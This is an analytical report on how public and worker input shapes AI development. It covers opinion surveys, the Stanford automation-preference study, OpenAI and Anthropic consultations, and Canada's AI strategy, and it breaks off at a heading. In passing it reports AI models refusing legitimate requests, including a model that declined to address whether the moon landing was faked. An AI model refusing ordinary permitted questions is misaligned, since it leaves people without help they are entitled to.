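Experts also disagree with one another. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A funder who consulted mainly company researchers would hear a more reassuring view of the industry than one who consulted universities.

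The public's views have not moved closer to those of experts since 2024. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% in 2024.

### Wanting solutions and wanting limits

People who hope that AI will cure cancer may also want strict limits on how companies develop it. The Public Record asked about both. When respondents chose the top three measures that would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% prioritising safety over growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing AI development for safety.

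These figures alone don't justify a company quoting the 48% who want cures as a reason to move faster, or a campaigner quoting the 44% who put safety before growth as a reason to slow down. Anthropic doesn't report how many people chose both, which could be anywhere from none to everyone who chose safety. The survey asked about hopes and measures in separate questions, so respondents never had to trade one against the other, for instance by saying whether they would accept a five-year delay to an Alzheimer's drug in return for more safety testing.

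Answers about limits also depend on how the question is asked. In the Public Record, 27% chose slowing down, but in Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. These results are compatible because someone may think AI is moving too fast but prefer legal liability to a general slowdown, especially with only three choices.

People also set limits on particular uses. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 adults what role AI should play in various areas. Two thirds accepted at least a small role in developing medicines, and about three quarters accepted one in forecasting the weather. But 73% wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith, and about two thirds wanted none in judging whether two people could fall in love. No more than about a third wanted AI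 to play a big role in any area. These results fit the low ranking of therapy and companionship in the Public Record, and they mean that accepting a use is much weaker than asking for it.

People outside the United States and people who use AI heavily also want limits on it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about AI agents that carry out tasks for people, found that people valued convenience but did not want to lose control. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. The Collective Intelligence Project says the 1,000 respondents came from around 70 countries, which averages about 14 per country, too few to compare nations. In the Public Record, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less keen on slowing it down, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, slightly more than the 71% of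 all respondents.

About 15% of Anthropic's interviewees worried about weak laws and oversight, while 12% worried that AI was too restricted, for example because it refused legitimate requests. Both worries are effectively requests for companies to change how they develop AI, but they don't appear in a count of hopes for cures or free time.

### What Anthropic has done with the answers

Anthropic told participants that it would use their answers to improve its models and services, and it says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It also says they "reinforced the importance of work we're already doing". Like the Dutch officials' response, this describes agreement with existing plans rather than a change to them.

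The clearest new activity is more research. In the same report, Anthropic announced an interview study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time, because so many people had said they wanted to live better, not just work faster. It also said it was designing further research on worries such as job losses. For people who wanted AI to cure disease or solve other social problems, it pointed to its Beneficial Deployments programme, through which it was working with scientists and non-profits to learn where Claude needs to improve. It did not announce extra money for this work or say that the interviews had changed which partners it chose.

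When Anthropic published the Public Record in June 2026, it described two of its recent policy proposals as "relevant to these findings" but didn't say the findings had shaped them. One would require independent safety tests for the most advanced models and let the government block or recall dangerous ones, which fits the public's wish for oversight. The other concerns job losses, the public's most common fear, and how to share AI's economic benefits. But Anthropic's summary of the proposals doesn't mention legal liability, the most popular measure in its survey.

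No known product, grant or policy decision cites either study. This is only weak evidence that the answers changed nothing, because companies rarely publish their reasons for such decisions, and an engineer may have read the interviews and fixed something without telling anyone. The follow-up research is the only public evidence that the answers redirected any work, and it might have happened anyway.

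Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly, which would allow a better test of whether the answers change what gets built. Before the next wave, it could publish how much staff time and computing power it devotes to medical research, tools for disabled people and safety. Afterwards, it could say which of these amounts it had changed because of the answers. Outsiders would still have to take its word for the reasons, but they could at least check whether the amounts had changed.

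## Which tasks workers want automated, and what AI companies build

Hopes such as curing disease or saving time are too broad to compare closely with what companies build. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University asked narrower questions, such as whether editors want AI to write articles or payroll clerks want it to correct past pay errors. They compared the answers with what AI could do and what start-ups were working on. Their headline finding is that 41% of start-up activity falls on tasks that workers have little wish to automate. That share would be slightly higher if start-ups were spread at random over the same tasks, so it doesn't show that investors ignore workers.

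### How the study worked

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The study was about AI agents, which work through software, so the team kept only tasks people can do on a computer. Between January and May 2025 it recruited workers through LinkedIn, two other online platforms and flyers, then dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents. That left 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

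Each worker gave a short spoken interview about their job, then rated tasks they had done before. For each task, they first said how much they would worry about being replaced if AI could do it completely, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do it for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The team chose this order so that workers would consider the drawbacks first. Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated how well current AI could do the tasks, with at least two experts rating each one.

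Combining the two ratings gives four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | High | High | 43.1% | Scheduling appointments with tax clients |
| Red Light | Low | High | 31.6% | Preparing meeting agendas |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% | Monitoring budgets |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% | Writing creative content |

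The budget example comes from Stanford HAI's summary, *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The summary also puts agendas and creative writing in the two low-desire zones, without specifying which belongs in which. The table is based on the assumptions that the experts thought AI was better at agendas than at creative writing, and that they thought it could schedule appointments.

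### What workers wanted

Workers gave 46.1% of the tasks an average rating above 3. (The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of the tasks, so they probably include tasks rated exactly 3.) The tasks workers most wanted automated were largely record-keeping and scheduling. Every tax preparer who rated scheduling appointments gave it a 5, and payroll clerks gave correcting past errors 4.6 on average. By contrast, editors gave writing articles 1.6 and ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage 1.5. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks were rated above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the work less tedious but wanted "No content creation."

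When workers rated a task 3 or higher, they could choose their reasons from a list. The most common was freeing up time for more valuable work (69%), followed by the task being repetitive and the hope of better quality (47% each). Stress was a reason in about a quarter of the answers.

In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed a fear or other negative feeling when asked how they imagined using AI. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared for their jobs, which is about 13% and 6% of all workers. Stanford HAI leaves out the 28%, which makes it look as if 45% of all workers doubted AI's accuracy. In Anthropic's American survey, 64% said they were worried about job loss, but that survey listed it among 20 possible harms, while the interviewed workers raised it themselves.

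The average ratings hide a lot of disagreement. If five workers answer 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, the task scores 3.2 and counts as wanted, although two of them don't want AI to do it at all. Shao and colleagues found that, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the variation in ratings came from differences between tasks. Nearly all the rest came from workers rating the same task differently.

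This makes the position of any single task very uncertain. The team collected about 7,000 ratings in total, or at most about eight per task. The variance was 0.066 between tasks and 1.254 between answers about the same task. With eight answers each, the share of the variation in task averages that reflects real differences between tasks is

0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.30

So about 70% of that variation depends on who happened to answer. The 844 tasks can still show a pattern as a group, but replacing a few respondents could have moved a task near the middle of the scale from Green Light to Red Light.

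Shao and colleagues also checked 238 tasks that had clearer ratings, and the share in each zone hardly changed. This check is better evidence for the shares than for the zones of individual tasks, because the team chose the 238 partly for having average ratings far from the overall mean, and some of those averages will have been extreme by chance.

### How much human involvement workers expect

Workers also rated how much a person would need to work with the AI on each task, from level 1 (not at all) to level 5 (continuously). Level 3, an equal partnership, was their most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

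Workers and experts agreed on the level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5%, including 16.4% where they were two levels higher, according to Stanford SALT Lab's project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Financial examiners, who check that financial firms follow the rules, mostly chose level 4 for their own work, while the experts mostly chose level 1. The experts chose the higher level for about a quarter of tasks. For example, they thought aerospace engineering needed continuous human involvement, while the engineers mostly expected an equal partnership.

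The survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as how much involvement workers want, and expect friction as AI improves. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which uses the ratings to estimate which parts of AI benchmarks matter most to workers, describes them the same way. An examiner who chose level 4 may want to stay in control, or may doubt that AI can do the job alone. At least part of the gap is probably a disagreement about what AI can do, like the one Pew found between the public and experts.

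### Do start-ups ignore what workers want?

The team looked at companies listed by Y Combinator, an American programme that funds very young companies. They used a language model to pick out 1,723 AI companies from the list of 5,156. For each company and task, the model judged from a short description whether people who do that task were among the product's intended users. Of the resulting company-task matches, 41.0% were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones.

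Those zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so about 44% of matches would fall there if they were spread at random. Shao and colleagues report no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task. Their data therefore suggest that start-ups give little weight to workers' wishes, rather than that they favour unwanted tasks. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because noise in the ratings could hide a modest link between what workers want and what start-ups build.

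A product can also match a task without automating it. The survey asked workers about handing a task over completely, while the matching was based only on who would use the product. Graphic designers gave creating designs and layouts a score of 1.78. A start-up that helps them remove backgrounds from photographs could match this task and count as building something unwanted, even if designers like the product.

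Counting companies also measures investment poorly. A start-up with two employees counts as much as one that has raised a billion dollars, and a company with a broad product counts once for every task it matches. *Follow the money* (2024), another study based on Y Combinator, uses company counts too. It warns that the programme may favour some kinds of start-up and recommends adding other sources of funding. These data exclude the biggest spenders on data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose spending is hard to assign to particular tasks because one data centre can serve both payroll clerks and graphic designers.

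Employers usually buy the software that people use at work, and they can gain from automating a task even if the worker doing it objects. We should therefore expect start-ups to follow employers' wishes more closely than workers'. That may be bad for workers without being bad for everyone else. For example, ticket agents would rather keep tracing lost baggage themselves, but passengers might prefer software that finds it faster. Workers know best what a task involves and how it feels to do it, but customers also have a stake in whether it is automated.

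Research seemed closer to workers' wishes. The team matched 1,222 papers on AI agents with the tasks and found more of them in the R&D Opportunity zone. But 1,169 of them matched a single computer science task, using expertise to create or apply new technology. Nearly any paper on AI agents does that, just as nearly any study of childhood cancer treatment fitted the British patients' first priority. A few tasks this broad could produce much of the pattern.

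The comparison with actual AI use is also hard to interpret. The ten occupations keenest on automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025, which Shao and colleagues call a mismatch. But O\*NET covers 923 occupations, so if all used Claude equally, any ten would account for about 1.1%. A fair comparison would adjust for the number of people in each occupation. A chatbot also couldn't do some of what these workers wanted, such as scheduling a tax client's appointment, which requires access to the calendar.

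Newer data reflect somewhat better on start-ups. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the matching with 2,283 AI companies from Y Combinator and 35 occupations in which workers wanted automation on average. About 92% of the companies matched at least one occupation. This is weak evidence that start-ups look for willing workers, because the matching was generous and there was no comparison with occupations where workers were reluctant. Start-ups tended to be more common in occupations where AI agents performed worse (a correlation of −0.34), but with 35 occupations that is only just distinguishable from chance.

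### What better AI does to the zones

The experts gave their ratings in early 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. Li and colleagues tested models on professional tasks based on what workers said they wanted to delegate. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released as the Stanford survey was ending, scored 21.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% in spring 2026. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 57.4%, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a similar trend on freelance projects. When that test came out, the best AI agent matched or beat a paid professional on 2.5% of the projects, and Fable 5 does so on 15.8%.

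Many tasks have therefore probably moved from R&D Opportunity to Green Light, and from Low Priority to Red Light. If AI became capable of all 844 tasks and workers' preferences stayed the same, about 56% would be Green Light and 44% Red Light. Technical limits now prevent AI from automating some tasks that workers would rather do themselves, and better models will remove those limits.

But people may well change their minds. Anthropic's late-2025 survey asked Americans how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks and how much AI involvement they would prefer in their own job. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, while 44% thought so about service and support. On most tasks, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Nearly half wanted none even in research and data analysis, which were among the tasks respondents thought AI did best. Still,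 the better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to accept it.

These respondents seem much less keen on AI than the Stanford workers, who were positive about fully automating nearly half of their tasks. This is probably partly because Anthropic sampled the general population, while most of the Stanford workers came from online platforms and all were in occupations that mainly use computers. The choice of tasks probably matters too, since a scientist may be glad to hand over filing but regard research as the best part of the job.

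*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found a similar link with trust. When people trusted an AI agent one point more on a five-point scale, they wanted about half a point more automation. They trusted human-AI teams about as much as human workers (3.43 and 3.41) and AI agents alone less (3.02), which fits the Stanford workers' preference for partnership. These are correlations, so general enthusiasm for technology could explain both the trust and the wish to delegate. In the Stanford data, the experts' capability ratings correlated only weakly with workers' wishes (0.17). If capability does change workers' minds, it may do so mainly once they see it for themselves.

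Workers would probably still be reluctant to hand over some tasks even if AI were perfect. Those in the Stanford survey were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, or tasks whose automation might put them out of work, though both links were fairly weak. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), 202 workers assessed 171 tasks and associated the ones most exposed to AI with more creativity, positive feelings and autonomy. If that finding holds, AI is spreading into some of the work people would most like to keep. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) has the same numbers of workers and tasks, so the two papers probably share a survey and aren't independent evidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the full Stanford survey since models improved.

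### A benchmark based on workers' answers

The Stanford survey's clearest practical result so far is the JobBench benchmark. AI companies use benchmarks to compare their models, so a popular one can influence what they try to improve. Li and colleagues based JobBench on the work that people in the survey wanted to hand over, whereas OpenAI chose the tasks in its GDPval benchmark for their economic value. Journalists, for example, wanted help checking facts against reference material. In GDPval's task for journalists, the AI edits an article using sources already collected. In JobBench's, it compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance and works out which communities are at risk.

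Meta cited the JobBench benchmark when it launched its model Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, according to *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a notice from ACTION, a research institute whose members helped build the benchmark. ACTION reports that Meta's model came first, but *Meta Sparks A Price War* puts it second, behind Claude Fable 5.

At least one large AI company, Meta, has used workers' answers, but only to advertise a finished model. There is no evidence that the answers changed how Meta trained the model, and a generally better model would score higher anyway. Li and colleagues ranked the occupations that wanted automation by their total wages, so a small or badly paid occupation could be left out no matter how much its workers wanted help.

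## Public input run by AI companies

The Stanford researchers asked workers which tasks AI should take over. AI companies that consult the public have usually asked how a model should behave, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice or write a speech for a politician. They have rarely asked what they should work on, such as whether to put more computing power into drug discovery or into a better coding assistant. A company could therefore follow the public's wishes on every question about behaviour without changing how much it spends on each project.

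Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI funded democratic experiments and surveyed people about its rules for models, and Anthropic drew a set of principles from public votes. All of these projects dealt with how AI should behave. Anthropic's later surveys and interviews asked what people hoped AI would do, but not how the company should divide its resources. The exercise closest to a spending decision was a commission that advised OpenAI's nonprofit in 2025 on charitable grants, not on the company's own research.

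In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI said it was limiting its grants to questions about model behaviour, partly because it could change a model as the public recommended and compare it with the original. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also cover AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits.

### Two experiments from 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design and test a democratic way of setting rules for AI. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The suggested questions included when an assistant should offer emotional support, and whether requests for a picture of "a CEO" should produce images of a varied set of people. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, and it said the answers mattered less than progress on the process.

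OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the findings of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 that applied. One team's participants agreed on guidelines for an AI assistant, including on vaccines, that more than 72% of each political group (Democrats, independents and Republicans) supported. But in every session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Several teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single survey is a weak basis for a lasting rule. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so later online surveys may overstate the public's optimism.

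OpenAI did not report that any of the ten projects had changed a model, but it did set up a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build public input into its systems. The grants therefore shifted some staff time towards more consultation.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on the public's answers. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they made a second list from the views of 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The sample left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

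Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off the subject. The researchers counted requests for things the model couldn't yet do as off the subject, so they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity.

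The researchers then wanted statements that different kinds of people supported, not just ones that were popular overall. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and each statement got a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 750 people and group B has 250. If everyone in A and 150 people in B agree with a statement, it has 90% support overall but scores only 1 × 0.6 = 0.60. A statement that 86% of each group supports is less popular overall but scores 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have got into the constitution.

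*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, so a minority spread evenly across both groups gets no protection.

The researchers set the cut-off by counting the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They found 95, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on being objective and on serving people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

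In the best-controlled test of public input in AI so far, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the company's principles and the other on the public's. The models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. Raters judged the company's model slightly more harmless, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer.

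The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. They also didn't ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, which is where most hard cases arise.

The experiment had at least one effect on a commercial product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research. This is unusually clear evidence of influence because the company named the source. But it was one principle among dozens, and Anthropic chose which to take.

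### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The company first published it in 2024 and drew on pilot studies with about 1,000 people for some of the changes in the next major version, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August 2025, OpenAI published a report on a larger exercise, which is the most detailed public account of how an AI company has handled requests from the public.

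OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person saw between five and 20 requests that a user might make, mostly on subjects where people disagree, with four possible responses to each. They ranked the responses and explained their rankings, but didn't read the Model Spec.

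OpenAI tested whether these rankings fitted the Model Spec by having one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the document. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI's account doesn't define agreement precisely, but if it means agreement about which of two responses is better, guessing would produce 50%. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with one another, because no set of rules can match people who disagree. A bigger problem is that OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, as the company points out. The model's rankings may have matched people's because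 of that training rather than because the Model Spec reflects their preferences. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the responses again without the document. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence that the rules match what people want.

OpenAI used two approaches to look for changes to the Model Spec where disagreement was greatest. In the first, a model read the rankings and comments, proposed new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the ranking model's choices closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated approach missed, including that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally.

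OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, sets out three of the outcomes.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| State more clearly that models may write political content for a broad audience | Adopted | Applies whichever politician, party or campaign the content is about, as long as it doesn't exploit the traits of a person or group to manipulate them |
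| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Already fitted OpenAI's intentions, but needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted change mainly clarified a rule that OpenAI already had. The old wording allowed "general" persuasive political content, which left it unclear whether a speech for a named candidate counted. OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals that would have changed more. Spanish councils similarly favoured residents' proposals that were cheap and fitted existing policy.

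OpenAI had good reasons for caution. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored campaign message can look harmless when one person asks for it, but ten million of them might distort an election. OpenAI also didn't ask participants to weigh erotica against the safety of children who use the same product. But these are defects in a survey that OpenAI itself designed. It also didn't show its final proposals to participants, who might have accepted a compromise or rejected the company's reading of their comments.

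About seven weeks after deferring the change on erotica, OpenAI said it would allow such content for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the policy to age limits on films and said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Many participants had wanted this change, but OpenAI had intended to move in this direction before the survey, so the announcement is poor evidence that their answers led to the decision.

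In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues returned to the same participants' answers. The participants had also rated criteria for what a good response to each request should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some contradict each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

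The researchers therefore published the full set and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. The shorter version is easier for a company to use, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. In a follow-up with 982 people, the criteria predicted the group's average ranking better than individual preferences. The response that scored higher on the criteria matched the group's ranking about 75% of the time and an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time.

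Hitzig and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models largely agree with the crowd, which is generous given that the models generally met about two of the four criteria on the short lists. They offer the dataset as a tool for diagnosis and debate, and say that a higher score is not always better and that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. This exercise required less of OpenAI than the 2025 one, which at least ended in decisions about the Model Spec.

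### The commission on OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is still overseen by one, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In April 2025 OpenAI appointed a commission to find out how the nonprofit's giving could address long-term social problems. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who headed a large Californian health foundation. Newsday reported that the commission's recommendations were not binding.

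The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) says in *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* that it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months, through listening sessions, roundtables and written requests for ideas. It says the organisations represent over seven million Americans. Those seven million people did not take part, and the leader of a union or a church may not want the same things as its members.

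The report quotes participants but doesn't count how many made each request, so it can't show which requests were most common. The table compares some of them with what followed.

| Participants' request | Commission's recommendation | What the Foundation has done |
|---|---|---|
| Money for trusted local groups, to use flexibly | A fast emergency fund, and long-term grants | Two rounds of $50 million for American nonprofits, mostly as unrestricted grants |
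| Education about how to use AI and what to be wary of | Pay for it through schools, libraries, congregations and local networks | AI training for local journalists, as part of a $9.5 million set of grants |
| A say in how money is distributed | Design the emergency fund with community partners, and report how public input changes decisions | Awards the grants itself, but used feedback from communities to set priorities for 2026 |
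| A share of the money companies make from people's data | Try paying an "AI dividend" in a rural or tribal area | Not among the fund's priorities for 2026 |

The two rounds of $50 million make up the People-First AI Fund. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, nearly 3,000 organisations applied in the first round, and 208 shared $40.5 million in December 2025, an average of about $195,000. The remaining $9.5 million went to further grants, mainly for health. One recipient helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, and another looks for new uses for existing drugs. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (October 2026) announced the second round, in which 163 nonprofits shared $50 million, an average of about $307,000.

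The best evidence that a company-run exercise redirected money is a fund from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's *Committing to communities* says it launched the fund "at the recommendation of our Nonprofit Commission". In 2026 the fund gave priority to local arts groups, local journalism and community services such as legal aid. This also fits the Commission's advice, which included paying for arts and local media. A foundation attached to an AI company would not obviously have thought of either.

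The report may not have led to the fund, though. OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* appeared the day after the report, so the company must have decided on the fund before the public had seen the recommendations. It may have been acting on an early draft or have planned something similar all along. OpenAI was also discussing its legal structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware at the time, which gave it a reason to seek community groups' goodwill whatever the Commission recommended. The Decoder presented the Commission from the start as an attempt to repair OpenAI's image.

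The fund also differs from the emergency fund the Commission proposed, which was meant to rescue local organisations that were losing other support, without the usual delays. The first grants came five months after the report. Applicants in 2026 had to be interested in exploring AI, although they didn't have to use OpenAI's products. A food bank about to close would need emergency money but might have little interest in experimenting with AI.

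Most of the Foundation's money is going elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI said the Foundation would start by committing $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. In 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, and that year's community fund is at most 5% of that amount. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, including one to help predict how the body absorbs new drugs. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists $100 million for a programme to at least double hepatitis C cure rates in eight states and localities. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have a joint $50 million programme to improve city services with AI.

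This is consistent with the Commission's recommendations, which also included spending on health, science and public services. But they were so broad, ranging from worker cooperatives to parks without AI, that almost any grant would have fit. The idea for the hepatitis C programme probably didn't come from the listening sessions, because OpenAI staff were already working on the disease with a health system, according to the Commission's report. The Commission also urged OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, but the company had already announced that it would in May 2025, two months before the report.

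Curing disease was also the most common hope in Anthropic's survey of Americans. The Foundation's spending on drug data may therefore be closer to the public's priorities than its spending on local theatres, even though only the theatre funding can be traced to public input. The Commission mostly heard from community organisations, which tend to want funding for groups like themselves.

### Legitimacy without power

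Critics have long argued that public participation can make an institution look democratic without reducing its power. In 1969 the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, as a form of "tokenism", because people who are consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. All the company exercises described here would fall on or near that rung.

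Mona Sloane and colleagues applied this criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn against "participation-washing", in which developers use people's time and knowledge and can then call a system participatory while giving those people little control over it. For *Going Public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees believed in participation, but it was expensive, scattered across their companies and poorly rewarded. Groves and colleagues conclude that it gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

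In 2023, OpenAI listed participation-washing among the problems that grant applicants should address. Perrigo (2024) asked in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* whether public input would ever bind the company. So far, it has not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final version. The public can comment but cannot vote or appeal.

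The OpenAI commission reports that some people who spoke to it also feared consultation would come after the real decisions. Some were sceptical of the commission's process because of a long history of "symbolic inclusion". The commission recommended that OpenAI's nonprofit publish how public input changes what the nonprofit does, or why it doesn't.

Two of the teams that received 2023 grants found that people who had discussed AI policy became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. Their views changed before OpenAI had acted on anything they said, which makes the critics' argument more plausible. A company may gain legitimacy merely by asking, as the Indonesian village votes also suggested.

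The companies reply that these are early experiments and that it would be reckless to bind themselves to the results. OpenAI says its consultations are meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. It says many changes to the Model Spec have come from public feedback, and it has published its survey data and its reasons for rejecting proposals. Few companies in any industry do as much. A thousand people who can read English also have no obvious right to set rules for more than a billion users, and a binding vote might have forced OpenAI to allow personalised political persuasion.

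I find this a convincing case against letting one survey determine the rules, but it doesn't answer the main criticism. OpenAI chose the subject, the example conversations, the model that measured agreement and the people who made the final decision. It could give up some control over any of these without promising to obey a poll. For example, an outside body could choose the questions, or OpenAI could commit to responding publicly to every proposal that reached a set level of support.

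Charitable grants would be an even easier place to start, because a mistake would cost money but wouldn't change how a model treats its users. Participants in the Southern California listening session asked for a part in deciding how resources are distributed. The Foundation could set aside $5 million of its next community fund and let residents of a few cities divide it by a binding vote. That would be a tenth of the 2026 fund and at most half a percent of what the Foundation has promised to invest in a year.

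## Government consultations on AI strategy

Governments also ask the public about AI, and unlike companies they can turn the answers into laws and national budgets. In October 2025 Canada's government invited the public to comment on a new national AI strategy and appointed a task force of experts to advise on it. It later published the public's answers and the experts' reports, followed by a funded strategy. We can compare what the public wanted, what the experts wanted and what the government funded.

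The public's input was advisory. The government set aside no money for the public to allocate, and its strategy contains no point-by-point response to what people asked for. In the foreword, the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, wrote only that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions for our country". OpenAI gave a fuller answer after its own survey, explaining why it had rejected some proposals.

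### Who answered and what they were asked

Canada's consultation ran from 1 to 31 October. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the federal innovation ministry (ISED), reports more than 11,300 respondents and over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. It was the largest public consultation in the ministry's history, but the average respondent answered fewer than six questions.

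Respondents chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of Canadians. About half described themselves as interested members of the public, 19% represented businesses and 13% were academics or researchers. Only 1,860 respondents named a sector. Of these, 645 were from information technology, and they made up about 6% of everyone who took part. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the web page that accompanies the summary, gives their share as 35% of respondents who named a sector. That figure makes it look as if the industry dominated the replies.

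Only 3,146 people gave their age. Of these, 4% were between 18 and 24, 5% were 65 or older, and four were under 18. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for less than 8% of the respondents who gave a location. The ministry can't check whether people who skipped these questions differed from those who answered.

The questions focused on growing the AI industry. Seven of the 26 were about commercialising AI or building up Canadian AI companies, including "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Three were about safety and public trust. None were about the environmental effects of data centres or the rights of artists whose work companies use to train AI.

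The task force had 28 members, each advising mainly on their own field. According to the affiliations listed in *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, an article by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, 12 worked for companies or investment firms and one for a union. Some had a direct interest in the result. Patrick Pichette, whose firm has invested in the Canadian language model company Cohere, advised the government to support national champions such as Cohere. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, was also a member. The final strategy devotes half a page to Cohere's strengths and promises to help Canadian models like Cohere's expand abroad. The advice may still be good, but experts can use a consultation to ask for support for their own work, as some people suspected Dutch scientists of doing.

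### The boycott

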